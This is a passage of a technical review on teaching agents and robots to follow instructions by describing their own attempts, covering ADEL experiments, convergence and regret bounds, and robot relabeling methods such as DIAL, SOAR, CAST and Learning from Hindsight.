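| Source of the attempts | Navigation | Word editing |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies (λ = 0.5) | 32.0% | 88.0% |
| Exploration policy only (λ = 1) | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| Agent's own policy only (λ = 0) | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Without the exploration policy, the agent never started learning. It got no descriptions of behavior it never produced, so the probability of that behavior stayed near zero under every instruction.

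In word editing, an untrained agent writes random characters, which almost never form a valid pattern, so even a perfect describer would have little to report except that the edit didn't work. This limits what an agent can learn from descriptions. REINFORCE also failed on this task, which suggests that a reward function would not remove the limit.

The navigation failure at λ = 0 is harder to interpret, because it could be due to the agent's aimless behavior, the describer or both. An untrained agent in a building moves around, and a person could describe its path with something like "circle the sofa and stop by the window". That description could teach the agent what "sofa" and "window" mean. But the describer in this experiment had learned from instructions for short, direct paths, so it may have been unable to describe wandering. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration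 in Vision-Language Navigation* raises this problem with describers trained on ideal routes, and uses a general vision-language model instead.

The success rate of zero is also odd, since Anderson and colleagues' random agent did better. The agent may have learned a useless habit by imitating its own attempts. For instance, if it had learned to stop where it started, it would have failed every time, because every goal was at least five meters away.

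The exploration policy also had a good deal of knowledge about the tasks built in. It generated shortest paths of two to six steps, and the paths in Anderson and colleagues' dataset are shortest paths of four to six steps, so its behavior was almost exactly the kind that people had written instructions for. With attempts from this policy alone, the agent came within three percentage points of its best result.

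Such paths are like demonstrations without instructions. They show competent movement, and the descriptions supply the request that each path would satisfy. The navigation experiment therefore shows that descriptions can turn existing sensible behavior into an agent that follows instructions, but not that they can produce sensible behavior from nothing.

Word editing depended more on the agent's own attempts, which raised its success rate from 55.7 to 88 percent. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that there are far more valid patterns than short paths, so a random pattern is less likely to resemble one people ask for. The agent's attempts to follow instructions steered training toward the useful patterns.

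### Who wrote the descriptions

Nguyen and colleagues simulated the describer instead of having people describe the agent's attempts, because human teachers would have been expensive and would have made the results impossible to reproduce exactly. Workers for Anderson and colleagues spent about 1,600 hours writing 21,567 navigation instructions, or roughly four and a half minutes on each. At that pace, 406,000 descriptions would take about 30,000 hours.

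The simulated describer had access to trajectories and the instructions that people had written for them. It worked as follows:

1. A program compared the agent's attempt with the correct trajectory for the instruction.
2. If the two were close enough, the program returned one of the human-written instructions for the correct trajectory. In navigation there were three of these, including the one that the agent had received.
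3. If they were not close enough, a network trained on the human-written instructions produced several candidate descriptions of the attempt.
4. A second network, trained to follow instructions, carried out each candidate. The program kept the candidates that led this network to do roughly what the agent had done.
5. The program picked at random from the remaining candidates and a blank description. If no candidate remained, the agent received the blank.

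Step 4 imitates a person who considers how a listener would interpret a sentence before saying it. If the agent walked to the bedroom and a candidate leads the second network to the kitchen, the candidate is probably false or too vague, and the program rejects it. However, this check requires a network that can already follow instructions, which is the ability the agent is supposed to learn.

The descriptions varied in quality. In word editing, the describer correctly explained the change from "bigots" to "vyivyovyvy" as replacing each consonant with "vy". In navigation, it told the agent to stop in front of "the table with the glass table with the glass doors". The agent still learned from such sentences, so the descriptions evidently did not have to be well written.

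The simulation weakens the results in several ways, most obviously because the experiments don't show how accurately people would describe an agent's attempts or how long they would be willing to keep describing them.

The feedback also contained some information about whether an attempt succeeded. In step 2, the program needed the correct trajectory, just as it would to give a reward. The instruction correctly describes any successful attempt, so this is not a flaw in itself.

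The simulated describer treated successes and failures differently. It gave nearly correct attempts a fluent human sentence and other attempts a machine-written sentence or a blank. In navigation, a path could count as nearly correct even if it differed somewhat from the correct one. A careful observer might have mentioned the difference, but the program returned the instruction for the correct path. In these cases the agent was imitating its own approximate successes, which it could also have done with a pass or fail mark. Nguyen and colleagues varied only λ, so their results don't show how much the agent learned from these cases and how much from descriptions of failures.

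Finally, the navigation describer learned from 4,315 paths with human-written instructions. Developers could have used the same data to train the agent directly by imitation. The agent never trained on these demonstrations, but the system still depended on them.

Word editing is better evidence on this point. The describer's training data contained instructions and the words before and after each edit, but no regular expressions. The second network in step 4 also produced edited words rather than regular expressions. The agent therefore learned to write regular expressions from a describer trained without any examples of them, whereas imitation would have required a teacher who could write them. The exploration policy did need valid regular expressions, but a program could generate these without information about which instruction each one satisfied.

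The central result holds despite these objections. In both tasks, the agent itself received neither rewards nor demonstrations, yet it learned to follow new instructions almost as well as an agent trained on demonstrations. The comparison was also fair in one respect, since the descriptions, demonstrations and rewards all came from simulated teachers.

### Evidence from human describers

Nobody appears to have tested ADEL with human describers since. Misra and colleagues, including two of ADEL's designers, still wrote in 2024 that the teacher would typically be a person.

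People who described behavior for other purposes provide some indirect evidence. Anderson and colleagues had workers look at a path through a building and write directions for a robot. People who later followed such directions succeeded 86.4 percent of the time, which suggests that most of the directions were clear and accurate, although some confused left and right.

The word-editing data also came from people. For *Learning with Latent Language* (2017), workers looked at examples of edited words and wrote their best guess at the rule. Before using the data, Nguyen and colleagues removed cases where the wording did not match the rule.

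For *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), workers watched three-second clips of people playing Atari video games and wrote instructions to match the clips. Three workers described each of 2,708 clips, which would make about 8,100 descriptions. The researchers checked these by hand in sets of six, discarded any set that contained a generic statement, and kept 6,870 descriptions. The descriptions helped train a model that gave an agent extra rewards, so the agent did not learn from descriptions alone.

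In all three cases, people described purposeful behavior: a direct route, a consistent rule or a game played by a human. An agent at the start of training behaves much less coherently, so its behavior may be harder to describe, and the descriptions may be less useful as instructions.

### Descriptions as an addition

Later systems have often combined descriptions with other feedback. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* applies descriptions to a version of the navigation task in which the agent moves continuously instead of jumping between fixed locations. At each step, an expert program supplies the correct action, as in DAgger. Afterward, a vision-language model describes the route the agent took, and the agent also learns to reproduce this route when given the description.

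Adding the descriptions raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2 to 62.6 percent. With only 90 percent of the expert data, the agent also surpassed the original method's best result. By that measure, the descriptions replaced about a tenth of the demonstrations.

The gain depended on giving less weight to descriptions that seemed to match the images poorly. When every description had full weight, success rose to only 58.6 percent. A fixed weight of 0.1 gave 59.1 percent. The adjustable weight averaged about 0.3. The published comparison includes no fixed weight near that, so part of the benefit may come from the average weight rather than the adjustment.

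Other systems keep some form of judgment. Xu and colleagues retain the reward for the original task. *AgentHER* (2026), a method for language-model agents, accepts a new goal only if two language models independently judge that the trajectory achieves it.

*AgentBrew* (2026) is closer to ILIAD. It trains agents that use software tools, and a language model rewrites each instruction to match what the agent accomplished. A language model that already uses tools competently would have less need for a separate exploration policy, because its failed attempts are more likely to contain something worth describing.

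## What can be proved about learning from descriptions?

The experiments with ADEL show that descriptions were enough to train an agent on two simulated tasks, but not how many descriptions other tasks would need, or whether some would need too many to be practical. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of ADEL converges to ideal behavior if the descriptions are specific enough to tell the agent's behaviors apart. Misra and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the number of descriptions an agent needs grows in proportion to the number of responses it could make. They also found an algorithm that avoids this growth if the agent already knows which features of its responses matter.

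### When ADEL converges

Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound on the error in ADEL's estimate of how often an ideal agent would perform each behavior. The theorem covers single-step tasks, where the agent takes one action a in a starting situation s.

Training proceeds in epochs. During an epoch the policy stays fixed while the agent attempts many requests and the describer describes each attempt. The system then fits a new policy to these descriptions and actions. If the first policy chooses among all actions with equal probability, the following holds after t epochs:

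‖P\*(a | s) − P̄ₜ(a | s)‖₂ ≤ (1 / σ_min) · √(2 ln|A| / t)

P\*(a | s) is how often the ideal agent takes each action, and P̄ₜ(a | s) is how often the trained agent took it, averaged over the epochs. The left side is the distance between these two lists of frequencies. |A| is the number of possible actions, and increasing it from a thousand to a million only doubles the number of epochs needed.

The remaining quantity, σ_min, measures how well descriptions tell behaviors apart. Formally, it is the smallest singular value of a table that gives the probability of each description for each action. For example, a mug can go in the cupboard or the pantry, and people swap the two words with probability ε:

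| | Mug goes in the cupboard | Mug goes in the pantry |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the mug in the cupboard" | 1 − ε | ε |
| "Put the mug in the pantry" | ε | 1 − ε |

Here σ_min is 1 − 2ε, for ε up to one half. If people want the mug in the cupboard a fraction p of the time, they say "cupboard" a fraction ε + (1 − 2ε)p of the time. As p goes from 0 to 1, this fraction ranges from 10 to 90 percent when ε is 0.1, but only from 40 to 60 percent when ε is 0.4, so one can learn much less about the behavior from the words in the second case.

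The bound then gives these numbers of epochs for a distance of at most 0.1, which puts each frequency within about 7 percentage points of the ideal:

| Probability of a swap (ε) | σ_min | Epochs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 217 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3,466 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No guarantee |

Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.4 divides σ_min by 4. Because the bound depends on σ_min times the square root of t, the same guarantee requires 16 times as many epochs. Learning can be faster than the bound guarantees. With no swaps, for example, the policy has exactly the right frequencies after one epoch.

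The swaps represent vagueness in both instructions and descriptions, not mistakes by the describer. The theorem assumes a consistent describer, who uses each sentence for a behavior exactly as often as that sentence would have been the original request. In the example, owners must therefore mix up "cupboard" and "pantry" as often as the describer does. If owners always used the right word and only the describer swapped the two, the theorem would not apply.

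σ_min is zero whenever two actions always get the same descriptions, which can happen even with a consistent describer. For example, a robot can put a mug on a counter with many slightly different movements that everyone would describe the same way. The agent then can't recover how often an ideal agent would use each movement. This may do no harm, since the owner would accept any of them, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

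The number of epochs is also a poor guide to the number of descriptions, because the proof assumes that each epoch contains unlimited attempts and that the system finds the best possible fit to them. The assumption of unlimited attempts helps to explain why ADEL can learn without an exploration policy in the proof, when the real agent learned almost nothing without one. An agent that writes random characters will eventually produce every valid pattern if it has unlimited attempts, but the real agent had a limited number.

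The bound applies to the averaged frequencies, not to the policy itself. To obtain a policy, Nguyen and colleagues let the agent act according to the average of its past policies and fit a new policy to descriptions of the resulting attempts. They prove that this policy approaches the ideal one but don't establish how quickly.

### A hidden reward

Misra and colleagues count individual descriptions instead of epochs. Each of T rounds goes as follows:

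1. The agent receives a context s, such as the layout of a house, and an instruction x.
2. It chooses a response y from K possibilities. A response can be a single action or a whole trajectory.
3. The describer produces a description of the response, drawn from a fixed distribution P(description | y, s). The agent sees the description but not the probabilities.

The agent's score for the round is P(x | y, s), the probability that the describer would use the original instruction to describe the response. This reward is hidden from the agent and used only in the analysis.

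Even an ideal response rarely scores 1, since people can describe the same behavior in several ways. Suppose the instruction is "put the mug in the fridge". If the robot does this, the describer might use those exact words 60 percent of the time and "place the cup in the fridge" otherwise. The best available score is then 0.6. If the robot instead leaves the mug beside the fridge, and the describer would mistake this for success 10 percent of the time, it scores 0.1. The shortfall of 0.5 is its *regret* for the round. Adding up the rounds gives the total regret:

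Reg(T) = Σ [max over y′ of P(xₜ | y′, sₜ) − P(xₜ | yₜ, sₜ)]

An algorithm learns successfully if its average regret per round approaches zero. Misra and colleagues considered scoring responses by the logarithm of the probability, but a single response with probability zero would make the regret infinite. They also considered the probability of the response given the instruction. This would require assumptions about how common each response is, which is what ADEL tries to estimate.

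The choice of score changes what counts as ideal behavior. In the earlier example of a house with two tables, ADEL is meant to reproduce people's preference for the kitchen table. Under the hidden reward, both tables are equally good if the describer is equally likely to write "go to the table" for either.

### Why the general problem is intractable

Misra and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) in some situation. They construct K possible worlds that differ in only one response.

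Each world has a single context and two instructions, A and B, which come up equally often. In world i, the describer labels response i as A with probability ½ + √(K/T) and as B otherwise. Every other response gets A or B with equal probability. The agent should therefore choose response i when the instruction is A and any other response when it is B. Each mistake incurs a loss of √(K/T), and the agent isn't told which world it is in.

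With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, the describer labels the special response A 60 percent of the time and each of the others A 50 percent of the time. Telling these rates apart takes roughly 100 descriptions of a response, so checking all 100 responses can use up all 10,000 rounds. The same holds for other numbers of responses K and rounds T, because checking one response takes about T/K descriptions. The agent may therefore make mistakes in a fixed share of the T rounds. Each mistake adds √(K/T) to the regret, so the total can be of order √(KT).

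In the theorem as printed, the regret is at least √(KT)/8 with probability at least 9 percent. The proof drops a constant factor, so the order of growth is more reliable than these exact figures.

The agent needs a number of descriptions proportional to K to keep its average regret low in such a world. This is manageable for a choice among 100 buttons, but a robot that chooses one of four directions 20 times in a row has more than a trillion possible trajectories, too many for any describer.

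Agents that learn from rewards can also face this difficulty. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a related bound for them in a setting where many responses lead to only a few outcomes. If one response in a million leads to the best outcome, and the agent can't tell in advance which responses share an outcome, it may need on the order of a million attempts.

This result doesn't contradict the ADEL theorem, in which the number of actions hardly matters, because that theorem counts epochs with unlimited attempts. The theorem also doesn't cover these worlds, where σ_min is zero because two descriptions can't distinguish more than two actions.

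### Learning from similar responses

In the worst-case worlds, a description of one response tells the agent nothing about the others. Real descriptions are more useful, since an agent that has seen many mugs put in fridges can guess how someone would describe the next one. Misra and colleagues express this with a *low-rank* assumption:

P(x | y, s) = f\*(x) · g\*(y, s)

Both f\*(x) and g\*(y, s) are lists of d numbers. The dot means multiplying them item by item and adding the results. The list g\* contains the relevant features of a response, and f\* specifies how much each feature counts toward a given description. The agent knows g\* and has to learn f\*.

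For example, one feature might measure how clearly a trajectory ends with the mug in the fridge, and another how clearly it ends with the mug on the counter. If a trajectory has features (0.9, 0.1) and the sentence "put the mug in the fridge" has weights (0.7, 0), the describer will use that sentence with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.63. Once the agent has learned the weights, it can make the same calculation for trajectories it has never tried.

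Misra and colleagues' algorithm, LORIL, does the following in each round:

1. It finds the weights that make all the descriptions so far most likely.
2. For each possible response, it estimates the probability that the describer would use the current instruction.
3. It adds a bonus to each estimate, which is larger for responses whose features differ from those the agent has already tried.
4. The agent makes the response with the highest total, and the system stores the new description.

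The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, the total is at least as high as the true value. A response with a high total is therefore either good or unfamiliar, and if it is unfamiliar, its description improves later estimates. With high probability, LORIL's regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. The regret also depends on d and on the range of possible weights the algorithm must consider, but not on K.

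This result depends on the known features, because low rank alone doesn't make the problem tractable. The worst-case worlds have only two descriptions, so they satisfy the low-rank formula with d = 2, however many responses there are. LORIL would do well in them only because the features would reveal which response was special. Misra and colleagues leave a sharper analysis of the case without known features to future work.

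LORIL learns to predict the describer and then searches for a response that should get the right description, whereas the usual training loop has the agent imitate described attempts. LORIL's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to agents trained by imitation. The search is simple when there are few enough responses for the agent to check them all, but not when there are a trillion. Misra and colleagues suggest that a second model could propose a shortlist, though they didn't test this.

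Two small experiments tested LORIL. The first used randomly generated probabilities that satisfied the low-rank assumption. In the second, the agent had to pick the image that matched an instruction about an object's type and color. The describer in this task did not satisfy the assumption, and the features came from a network trained on images without labels. The comparison methods included one that always chose the response with the best estimate and one that sometimes chose at random.

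LORIL's regret was 12.3 percent lower than the next best method's in the first experiment, averaged over three runs, and 4.8 percent lower in the second, over five. These gains suggest that the bonus can help even when the assumption fails, but they are small. Misra and colleagues note that neither task was designed to make exploration difficult. Both tasks also involved a single choice per round, so the results don't show that the method works for trajectories.

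### What the proofs leave out

Neither set of proofs covers an agent that observes and reacts over many steps. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, for goals that a fixed rule computes from the final state, as in hindsight experience replay. The agent repeatedly imitates its own attempts, each relabeled with the goal it reached and the number of steps it took.

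They prove that this leads to optimal behavior in deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same effect. If the environment is slightly random, the behavior is still near-optimal under certain conditions, such as when the deterministic version has only one optimal policy. A variant that always mixes in some random actions does not need these conditions. When the environment is more random, a tiny change in it can abruptly change how well the agent reaches its goals. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a finite number of states, and its rule never gives a false description.

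A describer's mistakes pose a different problem for Misra and colleagues' theory, because it defines success by the describer's own habits. If the describer always calls the freezer "the fridge", the agent can reach zero regret by putting every mug in the freezer. The proof also assumes that these habits stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a person who gets tired or becomes stricter over time. In the conference version of the paper, Misra and colleagues warn that if a language model writes the descriptions, its hallucinations and bias could lead to undesired behavior, but they consider this outside the scope of their study.

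*AgentHER* offers a rough bound for imperfect descriptions. If a fraction p of the accepted descriptions are correct, the gain over training on successes alone is at least:

p · Δ − (1 − p) · h

Here Δ is the gain from perfectly checked descriptions, and h is a limit on the harm from a false one. With the paper's two judges, p is 0.971, so the bound is positive if h is less than about 33 times Δ. With one judge, p is 0.941, and h must be less than about 16 times Δ. The paper presents this as a plausibility argument, not a guarantee. The formula also does not distinguish a mistake that recurs in every description of a freezer from scattered mistakes that might cancel out.

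In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) present a broader theory of verbal feedback that allows for some errors in the feedback. Their agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its task and rules out those that conflict with the feedback. The feedback can be noisy, but the true hypothesis must fit it best on average. The theory therefore covers a describer who occasionally confuses two words, but not one who always confuses them.

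They also show how much the content of feedback can matter. In one example, an agent has to find the right sequence of five steps, with ten options for each. Their measure of difficulty is on the order of 100,000 if the agent is told only whether the whole sequence is right, about 50 if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and about 5 if it also corrects that step. A full demonstration reduces it to a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps or options.

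Xu, Nie and colleagues don't include descriptions of the agent's behavior in this comparison. In their example, a list of the steps the agent took would be useless, because the agent already knows them and the list contains no information about the right steps. Descriptions help in Misra and colleagues' setting because they teach the agent what instructions mean. An agent that already understands an instruction but can't work out how to carry it out may learn very little from an accurate description of its latest failure.

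## How are robots trained from descriptions of their behavior?

Robotics researchers first gathered large numbers of descriptions by having one person steer a robot arm and another later watch the recording and write an instruction that fitted it. The robot then learned by imitating the recordings. Vision-language models now write many of these descriptions, and some systems use the models to describe a robot's own failures while it is still training.

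### Human annotators

In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet used about seven hours of "play" in a simulated room. Without set tasks, the operators opened and closed a drawer, slid a door, pressed buttons and moved a block around.

The researchers cut the recording into about 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds each. Every window shows how to reach its own final image, so the system could use that image as a goal, much as hindsight experience replay uses coordinates. Annotators also wrote a sentence for 10,000 of the windows. The researchers trained a single network on both kinds of goal, so it could learn most of its movements from images and needed the sentences mainly to connect words with those movements.

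Annotators saw the clip in a loop, next to its first and last frames, and answered the question "How do I go from start to finish?" Their instructions were to describe only the main actions, in words they might use to get another person to produce a similar video. This favored "open the drawer" over a list of hand movements. The researchers considered collecting several sentences per clip but settled on one, because annotators found it hard to vary the wording for simple actions and paying for more sentences per clip would have left money for fewer clips.

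The robot trained on play succeeded on 68.6 percent of instructions covering 18 tasks. A robot that imitated 1,800 purpose-made demonstrations, also paired with descriptions, succeeded on 20.0 percent. The demonstrations totaled only about an hour and a half, but when the researchers cut the play data to the same length, the robot trained on it still succeeded on 47.1 percent.

Lynch and Sermanet emphasize that people labeled less than 1 percent of the data. This is a percentage of overlapping windows, so it understates how much labeling people did. The ten thousand labeled clips, each one to two seconds long, add up to three to six hours of video, compared with seven hours of play.

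*Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) moved to physical robots and far more descriptions. Ten operators used four robot arms to push plastic blocks around a board. They received prompts such as "make a square shape out of the blocks", which they could ignore and which the researchers later discarded. The recordings used for training totaled 2,700 hours, in episodes of about ten minutes.

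The 64 annotators did not receive ready-made clips. Each watched a whole episode, picked out 24 behaviors, marked where each one started and ended, and wrote a command for it. Lynch and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones that annotators had written for randomly chosen windows, and with the instructions that people gave the finished robot:

| | Refers to an object or location | Combines several actions |
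|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of random windows | 47% | 16% |
| Descriptions of behaviors the annotator picked | 83% | Under 1% |
| Instructions people gave the robot | 84% | Under 1% |

Letting annotators choose what to describe therefore made their descriptions much more like real requests, and descriptions must resemble real requests to work as instructions.

The robot trained on 299,000 descriptions, 87,000 of them unique. Lynch and colleagues estimate that it could follow 93.5 percent of these 87,000 commands, based on ten trials for each of 20 randomly chosen ones. Because the commands came from the annotators' own descriptions, this result is weak evidence of how well the robot would follow unfamiliar requests. The robot completed 85 percent of longer tasks, such as arranging the blocks into a shape, when a person could give new instructions as the blocks moved, compared with 25 percent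 when the person had to choose all the instructions in advance.

Annotation was slower than driving the robots, even with 16 times as many annotators as robots. By the time training started, the described segments covered only 18 percent of the recorded hours. Part of this shortfall is built into the procedure, because 24 segments of about six seconds cover less than two and a half minutes of a ten-minute episode. More descriptions would probably have helped, since each doubling of the data in a simulated version of the task still improved performance, though by less each time.

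### Models take over the describing

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, tried to make more use of a small number of human descriptions. Operators had carried out 80,000 successful demonstrations in an office kitchen in response to 551 fixed commands such as "pick water bottle". Annotators wrote two descriptions for each of 2,800 demonstrations, after seeing only the first and last frames.

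Their method, DIAL, used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well a sentence matches an image. CLIP then labeled all 80,000 demonstrations by choosing from 18,719 candidate sentences, about half from the annotators and half from the language model GPT-3. The new labels could include details that the original command left out, such as which side of the table a can was on. The robot learned by imitating the demonstrations under both the old and the new labels.

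Xiao and colleagues tested the robot on 60 instructions absent from its training, such as "raise the left most can". When trained on the original commands and the human descriptions, it succeeded 42.5 percent of the time. Adding 38,516 machine-chosen labels raised the success rate to 60.0 percent. Swapping in synonyms, or having GPT-3 rewrite the instructions without reference to the images, lowered the rate to 30 percent or less. The benefit therefore came from labels that matched what happened in each recording, not simply from more varied language.

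More labels also meant more false ones, and the researchers tried several rules for deciding which to keep:

| Labels kept | Number | Judged accurate | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for each demonstration | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Ten best matches for each demonstration | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Matches with a confidence of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
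| Matches with a confidence of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Matches with a confidence of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

The robot did worse with either of the two least accurate label sets than with no machine labels. Each success rate comes from 80 trials, so the best two results differ by only three successes. Almost a third of the labels in the best-performing set were false, so the robot tolerated many errors.

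DIAL's recordings still came from skilled operators, who had thrown out their failures. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) let robots collect their own data. In its system, SOAR, a vision-language model picked a feasible task from a prepared list, a robot arm attempted it, and the model classified the attempt as a success or failure from the last frame. Five arms produced more than 30,000 trajectories this way. Training on them raised the average success rate across ten scenes from 28 to 57 percent.

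SOAR relabels attempts in hindsight with images instead of words. The policy learns to reach images that occurred later in the same attempt, and a separate image-editing model turns the owner's instruction into a goal image. If the vision-language model mistakes a failed attempt to open a drawer for a success, the image of the closed drawer is still a correct goal for that attempt, whereas a policy trained on the same attempt with the sentence "open the drawer" would learn the wrong behavior.

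Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on six tasks. With data from the same scene, the image-based policy improved from 33 to 58 percent, and a policy trained on sentences improved from 0 to 32 percent. The image-based policy finished well ahead, but it started ahead and gained fewer percentage points. The sentences described the tasks the robot had been told to attempt, not what it did. The experiment therefore illustrates the danger of false labels, but it does not show that images are better than accurate descriptions.

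### When a robot ignores the words

Even accurate descriptions can fail to teach a robot to follow instructions. If the robot opens the drawer in every recording where it sees a closed one, it can choose the right movements from the image alone. It may then open the drawer whatever it is told to do.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, addressed this problem for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models trained further to control robots. A VLA learns to use the instruction only if the words help predict the action better than the image alone does. The researchers therefore added descriptions of things the robot could have done but didn't. For a robot that turned right toward a hallway, a vision-language model might propose turning left toward a door. A simpler policy, which understood only commands like "turn left", supplied the movements to match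 these descriptions.

The navigation recordings had no language at first, so the model also had to describe what the robot had done. It wrote 320,000 descriptions from the images, then compared them with the robot's recorded turns and kept 65,000. Human judges still found only about 60 percent of a sample fully accurate. The model usually recognized the objects but often misdescribed how the robot moved relative to them. For example, it described a robot as following a path that the robot had left.

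Adding the alternatives roughly doubled the success rate compared with training on descriptions alone, both in navigation and when a robot arm had to choose between several objects. When the arm had only one plausible thing to do, the two versions performed about equally well.

### What to tell the describer

In 2026, developers of robot datasets often give the model that writes the descriptions the intended task as well as the video. *EgoSteer* (2026) instructs the model to treat the task name as the "absolute ground truth" for what the robot is handling and how, and not to mistake the colored tape on the robot's fingers for a tool. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) also provides the original task name, and queries the model separately about each of four aspects of a segment, such as its physical motion.

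This is reasonable for demonstrations, which usually show the intended task, but it would make the model more likely to describe a failed attempt as a success. People also remain involved where accuracy matters most. For *HEIR* (2026), human annotators labeled recordings of robots carrying out spoken requests, and GPT-5.6 added a subgoal and a completion condition to each segment. The team then checked every episode against the recordings and corrected errors.

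Xu and colleagues, who trained the simulated arm to close a microwave, needed descriptions of failures. In their prompt, they included the original instruction but warned that the robot may have done something different, and they asked for a description of what it "ACTUALLY DID".

### Learning from failures during training

Their method, Learning from Hindsight, extends a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In the main experiments, GRPO has the robot attempt the same instruction eight times and scores each attempt 1 or 0. It then calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

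advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes actions more likely if they come from an attempt with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. If one of the eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. A robot that rarely succeeds will learn nothing from most of its attempts.

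Learning from Hindsight gives such a group a second chance:

1. **Select.** If the average score is below 0.8, the system picks one of the failed attempts at random.
2. **Describe.** A vision-language model receives the video, the original instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. It looks for signs that the gripper touched something, such as an object moving. If it finds none, it returns "Nothing", and the system does not relabel the group. Otherwise it writes an instruction for what the robot did.
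3. **Score.** The same model scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, with 0.5 for an unclear outcome.
4. **Train.** GRPO calculates new advantages and updates the policy under the new instruction. It also still trains on the original instruction and scores.

Suppose that a robot fails eight times to "put the green container in the bowl", and the model describes one of the attempts as "put the tape in the bowl":

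| What the robot did | Attempts | Original score | Original advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the tape in the bowl | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Moved the container toward the bowl | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Touched nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |

All eight attempts must share one new instruction because an advantage compares attempts at the same task. Sharing it also gives the robot examples of what not to do when asked for the tape, which it would not get from imitating only the three successes. The method still needs attempts with different outcomes. If all eight had put the tape in the bowl, they would all score 1 and the advantages would be zero again.

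The 0.8 threshold worked better than relabeling only the groups in which every attempt failed, since a group with a few successes can also contain useful failures. It also worked better than relabeling every group. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra labels diluted what the robot was learning about the original task.

### Correcting for the change of instruction

The relabeled attempts are off-policy data, because the robot made them under a different instruction. Q-learning can use such data as it is, but GRPO adjusts the policy directly, so it has to account for how likely the recorded actions would be under the new instruction. Learning from Hindsight weights each action by a ratio:

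π_new(a | o, g′) / π_old(a | o, g)

The denominator is the probability the robot assigned to action a when it took it, given its observation o and the original instruction g. The numerator is the probability the policy now in training assigns to the same action under the new instruction g′. A ratio of 0.5 means the action is half as likely under the new instruction, so it counts for less.

Strictly speaking, this isn't enough, because with a different instruction the robot might never have reached the point where it took the action. The exact correction, from *Hindsight policy gradients*, therefore multiplies the ratios for all the steps up to that point. Over a long attempt, the product can become very large or very small, even if each ratio is close to 1. For example, multiplying 400 ratios of 0.94 gives about 0.00000000002.

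In Xu and colleagues' data, the median ratio for a single step was 0.94, but the median product of the ratios was about two trillionths. One product in six was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The largest tenth of the products carried 69 percent of the total weight, so a small part of the data would have dominated training. The robot learned less well with the exact correction than with ordinary GRPO.

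Xu and colleagues therefore use only the ratio for the current step. This introduces a bias, because it ignores how the robot reached that step, but it makes training much more stable. The bias should be small when the two instructions call for similar movements, as "put the tape in the bowl" and "put the green container in the bowl" often do. The system also caps the influence of the relabeled attempts on each update, in case some descriptions are wrong.

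### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The main tests used four sets of ten simulated tasks. The robot had trained on demonstrations in the same scenes, but the tasks now named a different object, destination or action. Ordinary GRPO took about 30 rounds of training to reach its best level. Learning from Hindsight reached the same level in six, so it needed about a fifth as many attempts. GRPO could learn from only 20 to 40 percent of its groups of attempts, and relabeling raised this to 70 to 80 percent.

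The researchers also gave GRPO a reward for partial progress toward the original instruction, as estimated by another model. Neither this nor training longer on each batch of attempts closed the gap. Learning from Hindsight also improved on GRPO with two other VLAs.

For the physical test, Xu and colleagues first trained a robot arm on 20 demonstrations for each of nine tasks. They then gave it a new task, putting the green container in the bowl. At first the arm never succeeded, and it often grabbed a roll of tape regardless of the instruction. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure. After 160 attempts, the arm succeeded 56 percent of the time with Learning from Hindsight and 22 percent with GRPO. The researchers trained the arm only once with each method, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

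Three further simulated experiments tested whether something simpler could explain the improvement:

- **Rephrasing only.** The system reworded the original instruction and kept the original scores.
- **New scores only.** The vision-language model scored the attempts, but against the original instruction.
- **Random scores.** The system assigned scores at random, so that groups of failures no longer had advantages of zero.

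All three gained little over GRPO and stayed well below the full method. The improvement thus depended on combining a new instruction with scores that fit it, which agrees with the shuffling test on the microwave task. In separate tests of label quality, the method did worse when the model could not answer "Nothing" or "unsure".

Describing the attempts requires extra computation. The vision-language model took about 155 seconds per round of training on eight high-end graphics processors. The extra computation may be worthwhile when each attempt takes up a physical robot and someone to supervise it, but it matters more in simulation, where attempts require few resources. A model with about an eighth as many parameters preserved most of the benefit.

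### Comparison with imitation

Xu and colleagues also tried imitating the relabeled attempts, using a method that other researchers had developed for language models. On one of the four sets of tasks, success after 20 rounds was as follows:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of relabeled attempts | 1.5% |
| GRPO without relabeling | 22.8% |
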